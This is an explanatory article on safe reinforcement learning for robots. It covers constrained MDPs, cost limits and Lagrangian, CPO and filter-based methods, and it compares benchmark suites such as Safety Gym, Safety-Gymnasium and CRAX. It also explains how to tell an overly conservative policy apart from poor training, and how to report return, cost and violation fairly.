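# Evaluating safe reinforcement learning policies on benchmark tasks and human-aware navigation

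## What a safe policy is and what it means for one to be too cautious

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores how well the step served the task. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action from what it observes. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, to increase the average return. Nothing in this procedure rules out harm, so if the quickest way to a high return leads through something fragile, training tends to produce a policy that goes through it.

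Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay below a set limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing such controllers. In its Goal task, for example, a small robot drives around a flat floor looking for a green circle. It earns reward for getting closer and a bonus for arriving, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The floor also has hazards, circular patches that the robot should avoid but can drive through, so the straight line to the goal may cross one. Each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, which is tallied separately from reward. The layout changes with every episode so that the robot can't memorise a route.

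### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard formal version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on it. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π, J_c(π) for its expected episode cost (the cost summed over one episode), and d for the cost limit. The problem is then to

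maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The highest return that any policy can reach within the limit is the constrained optimum. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster benchmark of the same kind, set d at 25. Under that limit the Safety Gym robot could spend 25 steps of an average episode inside hazards. (Theoretical work usually gives later steps less weight, through a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Both benchmarks report plain sums.)

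A designer could instead combine the two signals by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell beforehand how safe a given penalty will make the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. The workable range can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region smaller than that circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its cost down but never learned to earn any reward. Ray and colleagues add that even if a fixed penalty eventually produces a safe policy, it does nothing to keep the agent within its safety requirements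 during training.

Even with separate reward and cost signals, someone still has to write a cost function that specifies harm correctly. Critics argue that constraints therefore just move the specification problem. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. They defend the separation as useful without claiming that it solves the problem. Whether a policy is too cautious depends on the chosen cost function and limit.

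Setting a limit, unlike setting a penalty, also implies that at some point the system is safe enough. Ray and colleagues call this a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost no longer make the system usefully safer. The idea of excessive caution depends on such a point. If every reduction in cost were useful, a robot that sacrificed return to lower its cost from 25 to 5 would have gained something by doing so.

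### What the limit applies to

The limit above applies to an average, so it permits very bad episodes if good ones offset them. For example, nine episodes at zero cost and one at 250 satisfy a limit of 25. A limit on the probability of harm caps the chance that the robot enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode, but it doesn't limit the amount of harm in the small share of episodes where this happens. A limit at every step caps the cost at each moment, so low cost at some steps does not permit higher cost later. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven such formulations, including one that limits the total cost of every episode.

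Probability limits are hard to train on directly, so researchers often replace them with limits on average cost. The replacement rests on a simple inequality. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of unsafe steps:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

If the expected number of unsafe steps stays below 0.05, so does the probability of harm, but the reverse does not hold. A robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of 100 and then spends 30 steps there has a probability of harm of 0.01, which is under a limit of 0.05. But its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.3, six times that limit. Training it to keep the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.05 would therefore push it to be more careful than its designer asked. Wachi and colleagues call such a replacement a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy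 that satisfies the substitute limit also satisfies the original.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this for humanoid and aerial robots, and also finds that the average-cost condition is sufficient for the probability limit but not necessary. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) also rewrites probability limits as cumulative costs, then adds slack that tightens the limits further to preserve the required safety up to a chosen time horizon. In both cases, the formulation itself can add some caution before training starts.

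Stricter safety requirements usually reduce return. Wachi and colleagues make this point about limits that must hold with certainty, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a cost bound of zero or less may lead to poor reward. This loss comes from the requirement itself. Each combination of cost function, kind of limit and threshold has its own constrained optimum, so a policy whose return is low but matches that optimum is doing as well as the designer's choice allows.

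### How the methods keep a policy within the limit

The crudest methods use the cost penalty already described. The CRAX benchmark includes PPOCost, which modifies PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to treat costs as negative rewards. P3O, also in CRAX, raises the penalty weight when the policy exceeds the limit.

Lagrangian methods automate the search for the weight. They replace the constrained problem with the objective

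J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. Training improves the policy for the current λ, raises λ when the cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. The simplicity of the scheme has made it a standard baseline, although, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain, the cost tends to overshoot the limit and oscillate around it.

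Trust-region methods put the limit into each update. Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, looks only at policies close to the current one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this neighbourhood as a ball in the space of policies, with a radius δ that the designer sets. Within the ball CPO picks the policy with the best estimated return whose estimated cost is at most d, using data from the current policy for both estimates. If no policy in the ball qualifies, it takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update of this kind can exceed the limit by at most

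√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the change that the new policy's choice of action makes to expected future cost, in the state where that change is largest. This is a loose guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it comes to about 1,400 times ε, whereas in their own experiments the cost settled close to the limit. The practical algorithm also works with approximations, and *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that the resulting errors force CPO into extra recovery steps, which do not always work well. For such reasons Achiam and colleagues suggest constraining a deliberately inflated cost, which in most of their experiments added the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. That is a safety margin, and a margin can turn into lost return.

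An ordinary policy does not observe how much cost it has already incurred in the current episode. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses state augmentation to add this information. The policy observes its remaining budget, which starts at d and falls with each cost. Once the budget runs out, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal task score for the rest of the episode. The robot can therefore drive boldly at first and more carefully as the budget runs low, and a single policy can learn to handle several different limits. The limit should hold in every episode, which is a stricter aim than in the basic CMDP. In theory this requires an infinite penalty, but practical versions use a finite one and so only approximate the guarantee.

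Safety filters check each action the policy chooses before the robot carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes filters that replace an unsafe action with a safe one (such as a random safe action or the output of a backup controller), filters that choose the nearest safe action, and masks that let the policy choose only from safe actions. Filters require a sound model of the robot and its surroundings, but with one they can give hard guarantees even during training, which the other families cannot.

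A filter can also make a robot more cautious. It approves only actions that it can verify, and as Krasowski and colleagues stress, it may reject safe actions, though it never approves an unsafe one. For example, a gap between two hazards might be wide enough for the robot but too narrow once the filter has allowed for every possible error in position. The robot then takes the long way round, whatever its policy proposes. Among people, this caution can contribute to freezing, where a robot stops or hesitates because every way forward looks unsafe. Scoring only the combined system would wrongly attribute the effect of the filter's safety margin to the policy.

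### Conservativeness and its look-alikes

Conservativeness is return that a policy gives up although the safety requirement did not demand it. For a policy that meets its limit, the natural measure is the shortfall from the constrained optimum:

shortfall = J*(d) − J_r(π),

where J*(d) is the highest return possible within the limit d. Suppose, in an invented task, that the limit is 25 and the constrained optimum is 12.

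| Policy | Return | Cost | Unused budget | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 23 | 11 |

Policies A and B have the same cost and leave the same budget unused, but only A gives up reward by doing so. B has found routes that are both fast and nearly free of hazards, so taking more risk would not increase its reward. Unused budget may therefore suggest that a policy is too conservative, but it does not establish this.

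The hint is stronger if exceeding the limit would raise the return. Suppose a reckless policy in this task had a return of 15 at a cost of 80. The designer could choose between policies at random before each episode, running the reckless one a quarter of the time and B otherwise. The average cost would be 23.75, which is within the limit, and the average return would be 12.75, so B's return of 12 could not have been the optimum. In general, under an average-cost limit, if some unsafe policy has a higher return than the constrained optimum, then any policy whose average cost is below the limit has a lower return than that optimum, though the difference may be tiny. This argument fails if the limit must hold in every episode, because the reckless episodes would break it.

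A policy that earns less than an unconstrained one is not necessarily too cautious, because the safety limit itself accounts for part of the gap. Achiam and colleagues designed their running task with the full reward outside the permitted region, so even a perfect safe policy would earn less than an unsafe one. The unconstrained policy's return is still useful as a ceiling. Tomilin and colleagues show one episode of their own Goal task in which an unconstrained policy drove through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained policy went around most of them and reached 31. If 33 is about the best that any policy could do in that episode, the constrained policy missed at most two goals through excess caution, and perhaps none.

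Policy C has the largest shortfall in the table, but suppose it barely moves because it never learned to steer. It would then avoid hazards for the same reason that it doesn't reach goals, and calling it cautious would misidentify the cause. A tester cannot tell the two explanations apart from the shortfall alone and has to look at what produced it. Achiam and colleagues, using a Lagrangian-type method on tasks with a simple point robot, started the multiplier at 1,000 and got policies that kept within the limit but could lose a good deal of return. The safety mechanism caused that loss. In CRAX, by contrast, Tomilin and colleagues changed a general PPO setting that restricts how far one update can move the policy. On a task where the robot pushes a block to a goal, this change alone raised the reward of three safe-learning methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Someone who had seen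 only the earlier scores might well have concluded that the methods were too cautious or that the task was hard.

All of this would be easier if testers knew the constrained optimum. Linear programming can compute it for a small problem with finitely many states and a known model, as Achiam and colleagues note, but they had no such method for the high-dimensional control tasks that interest roboticists. A tester can still bound the optimum from below and above. If another policy meets the limit and earns more return than the one under test, the tested policy falls short of the optimum by at least the difference. A well-trained unconstrained policy gives a rough upper bound. If the two bounds are far apart, the test does not show how much return the policy gave up needlessly.

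## Choosing control tasks for the test

A tester can bound the constrained optimum much more closely on some tasks than on others. On some, a low return clearly indicates needless caution, while on others it could have many causes. Several research groups have published suites of ready-made simulated tasks with fixed robots, rewards and costs. To choose among these tasks, a tester mainly needs to know what obstacles each one contains.

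### What a task needs

Reward and cost have to conflict. If the quickest way to the goal is also harmless, any competent policy will be safe, and the test can't measure how much reward a policy gives up to be safe. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues also trained ordinary algorithms that ignore cost, to show that doing the task well doesn't automatically produce safe behaviour.

Whether reward and safety conflict also depends on the cost limit. In CRAX, PPO trained without regard for cost still finished below the limit of 25 on the easiest level of two tasks, with average costs of about 20 on Height and 15 on Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the limit doesn't bind there, meaning that lifting it would not raise the return. This conclusion is less certain for Height, where SAC, another general algorithm that ignores cost, exceeded the limit. But PPO achieved its return while staying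 within the limit, so if a safe-learning method earns much less on the same task, the limit can't be the reason, and the tester can look for excess caution or poor training. Such a task is therefore rather good for detecting unnecessary caution, though it can't show how much return is lost by staying within a limit.

Layouts should change between episodes, as they do in Safety Gym, which draws object positions at random from continuous ranges. The robot then cannot memorise a route, so it needs as much clearance as its sensors and steering require, and a tester can check whether it keeps more than that. Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing, although their tool allows it. The standard tasks therefore test a policy on new arrangements of the same kind, but not under distribution shift, such as twice as many hazards as in training.

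A suite also needs easy and hard versions of each task. Tomilin and colleagues designed the lowest level of CRAX so that most existing methods would learn something reasonable, and the highest to leave a lot of room for improvement. Without the easy version, a tester may have only results that are hard to interpret. On the hardest level of their Lift task, for example, a six-legged robot has to walk on its two middle legs, and every method that kept to the cost limit earned almost no reward. A tester can't tell from those scores alone whether the methods failed to find the gait or the robot can't walk that way, in which case earning almost nothing is about the best possible.

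A version of each task with no hazards is the most useful thing a suite can offer for telling caution from incompetence. Safety Gym has one, called level 0, for every combination of robot and task. Ray and colleagues meant it for debugging ordinary reinforcement learning, but a tester can also train the safe-learning method on it. With no hazards, the cost signal is always zero, so a Lagrangian penalty is zero whatever the multiplier. If the robot still barely moves, the cause is something other than caution.

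If the robot does well at level 0 but stalls once hazards appear, training it again with the hazards in place but no cost attached to them can help show why. Safety Gym supports this because the user can set whether each kind of object carries a cost. The extra run shows how much reward the robot can get in those layouts. Any further loss of reward when the hazards carry a cost again comes from the cost, though part of that loss may be unavoidable under the cost limit.

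CRAX imposes some constraint at every level, so the closest it has to a control task is the unconstrained PPO run. That run is worth checking because even PPO failed to learn a meaningful policy from camera images on five of the eight tasks. On those tasks, a score that looks cautious would not be evidence of caution.

### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Safety Gym set the pattern for several later suites. Ray and colleagues combined three robots with three tasks at three levels (0 to 2), which makes 27 environments. Only the 18 at levels 1 and 2 have constraints.

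The robots differ mostly in how hard they are to control:

- Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards.
- Car has two separately driven wheels, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight.
- Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Its designers shaped it so that random movements should keep it upright and get it somewhere, which gives learning a place to start.

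How hard a robot is to control affects how easily a tester can interpret the result. If Point stays away from a goal, caution is a plausible reason, since the robot is easy to steer. With Doggo, the tester first has to check whether it learned to walk.

Besides Goal, the tasks are Button and Push. In Button, several fixed buttons stand around the arena and the robot has to touch the highlighted one, after which another lights up. In Push, it has to move a box into a goal area. Push rewards the robot both for getting closer to the box and for getting the box closer to the goal, so a robot that drives up to the box and stops earns some return without moving the box.

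The robot has to avoid several kinds of object. It can drive through hazards, while vases are small fragile blocks that incur cost if it touches or moves them. Pillars are rigid and block the way, and gremlins move around quickly, so the robot has to keep out of their path. In Button, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Goal has hazards at both constrained levels and penalizes contact with vases only at level 2. Level 1 has one vase that the robot may hit without penalty, so a policy that steers well clear of it avoids more than the task requires. Push has hazards at both levels and adds pillars at level 2. Button has hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons at both levels, but level 2 is denser.

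Safety Gym specifies the cost but not the limit, which it leaves to the user. The charge of 1 per step for entering a hazard applies to every other unsafe event too. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym, object that this loses information. A robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying, and touching two things at once costs no more than touching one. CRAX grades many of its costs. In its Goal task, a round hazard that the robot can drive through costs, at each step, an amount proportional to

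max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius).

A robot nine-tenths of the way out from the centre therefore incurs a tenth of the cost it would at the centre. An episode cost of 25 no longer corresponds to a fixed number of unsafe steps, so policies with the same unused budget can drive quite differently.

Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium partly because Safety Gym relied on software that received no updates after 2021. They kept the three robots and added a racecar, which steers with its front wheel like a real car, and an ant, another four-legged robot. They also added speed-limit tasks, in which standard simulated runners earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 at every step above a set speed. The suite includes more realistic scenes for testing with cameras, such as a construction site and a racetrack, and these also have a level 0 without hazards. In another task,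 a pair of robotic hands throws and catches an object while keeping certain finger joints within a narrower range than the hardware allows.

In its multi-agent tasks, separate policies control different parts of a single body, such as the front and back legs of the ant, rather than several robots in one space. The tasks test whether controllers can share a safety limit, which has little to do with moving through traffic.

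One of the inherited tasks comes with something close to a known answer. In Circle, the robot earns at each step

(v · [−y, x]) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − ρ|),

where (x, y) is its position, v its velocity and ρ the radius of a circle drawn on the floor. The top of the fraction is large when the robot moves fast around the centre, and the bottom grows as it strays from the circle. Walls cut off the two sides of the circle, and each step with |x| beyond the walls costs 1. Ji and colleagues can therefore mark on the floor plan the best path that never crosses a wall. A tester can lay the robot's actual path over it and see how much room the robot leaves. The marked path is slightly too strict as a yardstick, since the suite's usual limit of 25 permits some steps outside.

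### What a harder level makes harder

CRAX (June 2026) has eight tasks, which Tomilin and colleagues grade by changing one main setting in each.

| Task | What the robot does | What incurs cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Reaches one goal after another | Entering or hitting hazards | 8 solid hazards join the 12 it can drive through |
| Push | Pushes a block into a goal | Entering or hitting hazards | The goal, at first still, moves away at 0.6 |
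| Circle | Orbits a point at a set radius | Leaving the boundary, entering hazards | The boundary shrinks and 2 hazards appear |
| Velocity | Moves forward | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit halves |
| Height | Moves forward | Rising above a ceiling | The ceiling drops from 1.30 m to 1.00 m |
| Lift | Walks forward on six legs | Putting a restricted foot down | 4 restricted feet instead of 2 |
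| Pathway | Walks along a path | Stepping in hazards, falling | The largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 m to 2 m |
| Reach | Moves a two-part arm to a target | Passing the arm over hazards | 10 hazards instead of 4 |

The levels get harder in different ways. In Push, the safety rule stays the same but the task gets harder because the robot has to anticipate where the goal will be, so an equally bold policy should be expected to earn a lower return at level 3. In Velocity, Height and Lift, the rule tightens, which can lower the constrained optimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In Goal, the surroundings get more crowded and the goals shrink. A return that falls from level to level therefore doesn't show that a policy is growing more cautious. The tester needs a comparison at each level, such as the best return that any method achieved within the limit.

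The labels can also be misleading. Reward and safety conflict at level 1 of Velocity, even though its speed limit, 1.0 times the speed that an unconstrained robot of the same build is supposed to reach, sounds like no restriction. Unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 1,153 with the humanoid on that level, against a cost limit of 25.

CRAX's main practical advantage is speed. Both the simulated physics and the learning run on a graphics processor (GPU), which can simulate thousands of copies of a task at once. On three tasks that CRAX shares with the older Safety-Gymnasium suite, Tomilin and colleagues measured between about 340,000 and a million steps per second for CRAX, while Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 on the same machine. Their standard training run is 500 million steps. Simulation alone would take seven hours to two days per run at Safety-Gymnasium's speeds.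 In CRAX, PPO finished a run of that length on the Reach task in 13 minutes, including learning. This speed makes it practical to repeat a run with other settings and so catch a badly chosen training parameter.

However, scores from the older suite don't carry over to CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made Goal and Push harder than the originals, and even the Point robot differs, since the CRAX version can move in any direction without turning first. They did compare the suites on one task that could be made almost identical in both, a speed limit for the ant. In both suites, the same type of Lagrangian method ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost around 25. That result is reassuring about the speed-limit tasks, but it is weak evidence about collisions, for which the GPU version of the physics engine still lacks some contact types.

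### Drones, cameras and disturbances

All of these suites concentrate on ground robots and legged machines, with an occasional arm. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, extend Safety Gym's design to drones and robot arms, including tasks that require reaching a point in three dimensions. They also add chase and defence tasks, which they say have no equivalent in Safety Gym, and more realistic contact, so that objects bounce off when hit. Because a drone can pass over an obstacle as well as around it, a tester can also look for caution in its vertical movement. GUARD offers the widest choice of bodies for testing whether a method is timid in general or only with one kind of body.

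HASARD, an earlier suite led by Tomilin, tests policies that take images from the agent's viewpoint as input. It uses ViZDoom, a platform built around a first-person shooter game. Tomilin and colleagues class it as having no three-dimensional physics. This removes one source of confusion, because the agent doesn't have to learn to balance before it can move, but it also means that HASARD can't be used to test how a policy manages the momentum of a real machine.

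The systems in safe-control-gym, from 2022, are much simpler. Zhao and colleagues describe them as a pole balanced on a cart and small rotorcraft that move in one or two dimensions. The suite adds disturbances, which users can inject into the robot's inputs, state and inertial properties, according to Ji and colleagues. Testers need disturbances to tell whether a cautious policy's wide margin is useful. The margin looks wasteful in a calm simulation, but it may keep the robot within the limit if the wind picks up or the robot is heavier than expected.

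### Speed limits and random layouts

The constrained optimum is easiest to estimate in speed-limit tasks. The rule concerns only the robot's own motion, which it can sense, and the best safe behaviour is roughly to run just under the limit. In CRAX, the humanoid's limit at level 1 is 1.41 metres per second, so a policy that averaged 1.0 would be using about 71 percent of the permitted speed. If an unconstrained run showed that the robot could go faster, the gap would most likely come from caution or an awkward gait. Speed is a better measure than return here because locomotion rewards often contain other terms. In Pathway, for instance, the robot also collects a bonus for every step on which it stays upright, so return alone overstates how far a nearly motionless robot got.

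That simplicity is also the weakness of these tasks. They lack the kind of uncertainty that a gap between two obstacles creates, and the robot never has to choose between a short risky route and a long safe one, so they can't reveal detours or hesitation. They may not separate methods well either. Ji and colleagues found that different safe-learning methods earned similar returns on speed-limit tasks. They also report that all the methods kept within the limit, although their own results include a humanoid policy with a cost of about 60 against a limit of 25.

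Ji and colleagues saw the methods' results diverge in randomised navigation, where training also fluctuated most. The robot has to judge distances from its sensors and decide whether to try a gap, so an overcautious policy can show up in many ways, from wide turns to standing still. But the best achievable return changes with every layout, so nobody can write it down as they can a speed limit. A low score may reflect poor steering or an unlucky draw of layouts as easily as caution. Looking at the robot's paths and running the task without hazards both help to tell these causes apart.

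A sensible test therefore includes both a speed-limit task and a hazard-navigation task. If a method runs close to the speed limit on an empty track but crawls through a field of hazards, its basic mechanism for using the budget probably works, and the tester should look at how it handles uncertainty or whether it learned to navigate at all. If it also runs at half the permitted speed on the empty track, the mechanism may be at fault.

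### Why a gremlin is no pedestrian

Button, with its moving gremlins, is the part of Safety Gym that looks most like moving among people, but it can't serve as a first test for robots in crowds. Ray and colleagues describe gremlins as simple moving objects, and the cost arises only on contact. A robot that cuts across someone's path and narrowly misses them would incur no cost, though a pedestrian would consider it an intrusion. People also have destinations, and they may step aside for a robot or expect it to step aside for them. Whether the robot is being prudent or just a nuisance by waiting depends on what they do next.

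Even a low return in Button is hard to attribute to the gremlins, because the robot also faces hazards and wrong buttons. In their own evaluation, Ray and colleagues added all the costs into one total with one limit. Safety Gym reports the cost of each kind of object separately, so a tester could see which kinds the robot ran into, but would need further runs with some of the objects removed to find out which kinds kept it away from the button.

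Ji and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in Safety-Gymnasium. They call human-centred constraints paramount where people and machines work together, but say their suite has not fully integrated them. They add that simulation results may not transfer to complex real applications. A good score on any of these suites is evidence about how a method handles a cost limit, but a robot meant for a crowded corridor needs tests with people, simulated or real.

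Computing time often determines which control tasks researchers choose. Ray and colleagues recommend six environments for anyone who doesn't have the computing time to run all 18. The six cover every robot, task and constrained level, but four use the Point robot, four use the Goal task, and only one contains gremlins. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full set of methods, tasks and levels in two weeks on one high-end GPU, and estimate that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

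| Question | Task set | Computing expense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the robot do the task at all? | Safety Gym level 0, with the same robot and task | One extra batch of runs |
| How far inside a simple rule does the policy stay? | Velocity in Safety-Gymnasium or CRAX | Low for the ant, whose return levelled off within 2 million steps |
| Does it take needless detours or hang back? | Safety Gym's selection of six, with level 0 alongside | Moderate, about a third of the full suite plus the level 0 runs |
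| How does the loss change as the rule tightens? | Velocity, Height and Lift in CRAX, all three levels | Needs a GPU; less than the two weeks for the full suite |
| Does a wide margin pay off when something goes wrong? | safe-control-gym with disturbances | Simple systems, no GPU simulation |

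## Measuring return and cost, and comparing methods fairly

Running a method on any of these tasks produces millions of rewards and costs, which a tester has to reduce to a few numbers. Some researchers used to plot the expected cost over training and prefer the method whose curve seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, while others counted how often the robot entered an unsafe state. With Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues proposed a fixed set of measures and a rule for ranking methods.

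### Final return, final cost and cost rate

Two of the measures describe the policy at the end of training: its average return J_r and its average episode cost J_c. The third, the cost rate, covers the whole training run:

ρ_c = total cost during training / total number of training steps.

Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to any unsafe step, so its cost rate is the share of training steps that were unsafe. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 and ran episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot that averaged exactly the limit throughout training would have a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. A higher rate means that training episodes exceeded the limit on average, even if the final policy respects it.

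The cost rate matters most for a robot that learns in the real world, the case Ray and colleagues had in mind. They want the measure to include everything the robot did while learning, because separate test episodes would leave out the harm done during training. If the robot trains entirely in simulation, its collisions there hurt nobody, and a tester who only wants to know whether the finished policy is safe can give the cost rate much less weight.

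The cost rate is also a coarse measure. Suppose that 10 percent of a robot's steps are unsafe for the first million steps and 2 percent after that. Its cost rate is 0.06 after two million steps and 0.028 after ten million, even though the number of unsafe steps has grown from 120,000 to 280,000. Comparisons therefore work best between runs of equal length.

Ray and colleagues also concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues distinguish such runs by averaging only the cost above the limit over training, then dividing by the limit. With a limit of 25, a run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 scores 0.5, while a run that stays at 25 scores 0, though both have a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues had argued against counting only the excess, reasoning that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk,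 whether above or below the limit. A tester can calculate and report both measures from the same training record.

### Normalised scores and the ranking rule

Returns on different tasks have very different scales. In CRAX, for instance, unconstrained PPO earns about 17 on the easiest level of Lift and over 8,000 on that of Pathway. To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues divide each measure by a reference value, which they get by training PPO on the same task without regard for cost:

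normalised return = J_r / J_r(ref)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c(ref) − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶

normalised cost rate = ρ_c / ρ_c(ref)

The Safety Gym ranking rule places any policy over the cost limit below any policy within it, however high its return. Between two policies that are within the limit after equal amounts of training, one beats the other if it does better on return or cost rate and at least as well on the other measure. This leaves some pairs unranked. Averaged over all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, one Lagrangian method had a normalised return of 0.33 and a normalised cost rate of 0.265, and another had 0.24 and 0.245. The first had a higher return but incurred more cost during training, so neither beats the other.

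Here is an invented example with a limit of 25:

| Policy | Return | Normalised return | Cost | Violation, limit 25 | Violation, limit 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained reference | 20 | 1.00 | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 8 | 0.40 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 0.75 | 35 | 0.10 | 0 |

B's violation is (35 − 25) / (125 − 25) = 0.10. A therefore ranks first, with only about half of B's return. If the designer had set the limit at 40, both policies would be within it and B would rank first on return, which is how Tomilin and colleagues pick a winner among safe policies. (Under the Safety Gym rule, B would also need a cost rate no higher than A's.)

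Neither robot behaves differently under the new limit, but A's unused budget has grown from 1 to 16, so A now looks cautious. That judgment would be unfair if A had been trained for a limit of 25. To compare the methods at a limit of 40, the tester should retrain both with that limit. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, trained a Lagrangian method separately for limits of 15, 25 and 35.

Such a strict rule prevents a high return from making up for unsafe behaviour. Without it, unconstrained PPO would win many of the comparisons. However, the rule also lets tiny differences in cost decide a comparison near the limit, where good safe-learning methods tend to end up. On the easiest level of the CRAX Goal task, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, while a Lagrangian method earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. Tomilin and colleagues count the FOCOPS result as unsafe and the Lagrangian result as the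 best safe one. In three further runs with the same settings, FOCOPS had a cost of 25.0.

Counting how often a method is safe has the same weakness. On the middle level of CRAX, PPOPID, a version of the PID Lagrangian method, met the limit on only half of the tasks but exceeded it by at most 1.5 on the others. PPOSauté, which tracks the remaining budget, met it on a quarter of the tasks, with costs of up to 280 on the rest. The percentages don't show how much larger PPOSauté's violations were. A tester should report how far each method exceeded the limit, with an interval around the average cost, and treat two methods as tied on safety if the data don't show which side of the limit they are on.

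Ray and colleagues allow for noise by accepting an average violation that is "within noise of zero". But because the formula sets negative values to zero, noise always pushes the average upwards. If the costs of many runs average exactly 25, the limit, with a standard deviation of 5, and the reference cost is 125, the average violation is about 0.02. The two Lagrangian methods above had average violations of 0.018 and 0.026, so their average costs may well have been at the limit.

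The cut-off also hides how cautious a policy is. A policy with a cost of 24 and one with a cost of 2 both have a violation of 0, so a table of normalised scores should always come with the raw costs.

The violation formula only makes sense for tasks where the reference policy breaks the limit. On the easiest level of Height in CRAX, the reference policy, unconstrained PPO, already satisfies the limit, so the formula's denominator falls back to one millionth, and a policy with a cost of 26 would get a violation of one million.

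Normalised return can also exceed 1. On the middle level of Goal, FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the limit and unconstrained PPO earned 30.0, which gives a normalised return of 2.4. The best unconstrained policy must earn at least as much as the best safe one, so PPO must have fallen far short of what was possible. Someone who took PPO's return as the upper bound would have concluded that a safe policy with a return of 30 gave up no return to stay safe, even though it had missed more than half of the return available.

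### What a limit of 25 permits

The limit of 25 has become a convention, but it is stricter in longer episodes. CRAX applies it to every task, although episodes last 200 steps in Reach, 500 in Lift, 1,000 in Goal and 2,000 in Push. The permitted cost therefore averages 0.125 per step in Reach and 0.0125 in Push. Comparing unused budgets across tasks requires knowing the episode length and, where costs are graded, their scale.

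Many methods also train on a different measure of cost from the one used to score them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, point out that benchmarks add up all costs in a finite episode with equal weight, while the usual way of predicting a new policy's cost assumes an endless episode in which later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1 percent of the same cost at the start. A total cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps discounts to about 2.5.

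In a simple test where cost depended only on position along a line, Dai and colleagues found that the standard prediction could be off by more than the change it was meant to predict. They blame such errors for poor compliance with cost limits on the common benchmarks. This explanation is most plausible for methods such as CPO, which choose each update by predicting its cost. Ray and colleagues found that CPO broke the limit on virtually all Safety Gym tasks, and they also suspected that approximation errors were the cause. A Lagrangian method can partly correct for such errors because it adjusts its multiplier using the measured cost.

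### Costs with the same average

Suppose one robot has a cost of 24 in every episode, and another has a cost of 240 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both have an average cost of 24 and a violation of 0, and if they behaved this way throughout training, their cost rates are also equal. But the second robot spends almost a quarter of its bad episode in a hazard. Whether that is worse depends on the harm. Ten short visits to a dusty patch of floor may do as much damage as one long visit, but a long stay in a fire is much worse than a few brief passes.

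The share of episodes without any cost is 0 percent for the first robot and 90 percent for the second. This measure is easy to compute and explain but, like a limit on the probability of harm, it does not reflect how high the cost is when there is one. A tester can capture this by averaging the cost over only the worst episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Over the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost is 24 for the first robot and 240 for the second.

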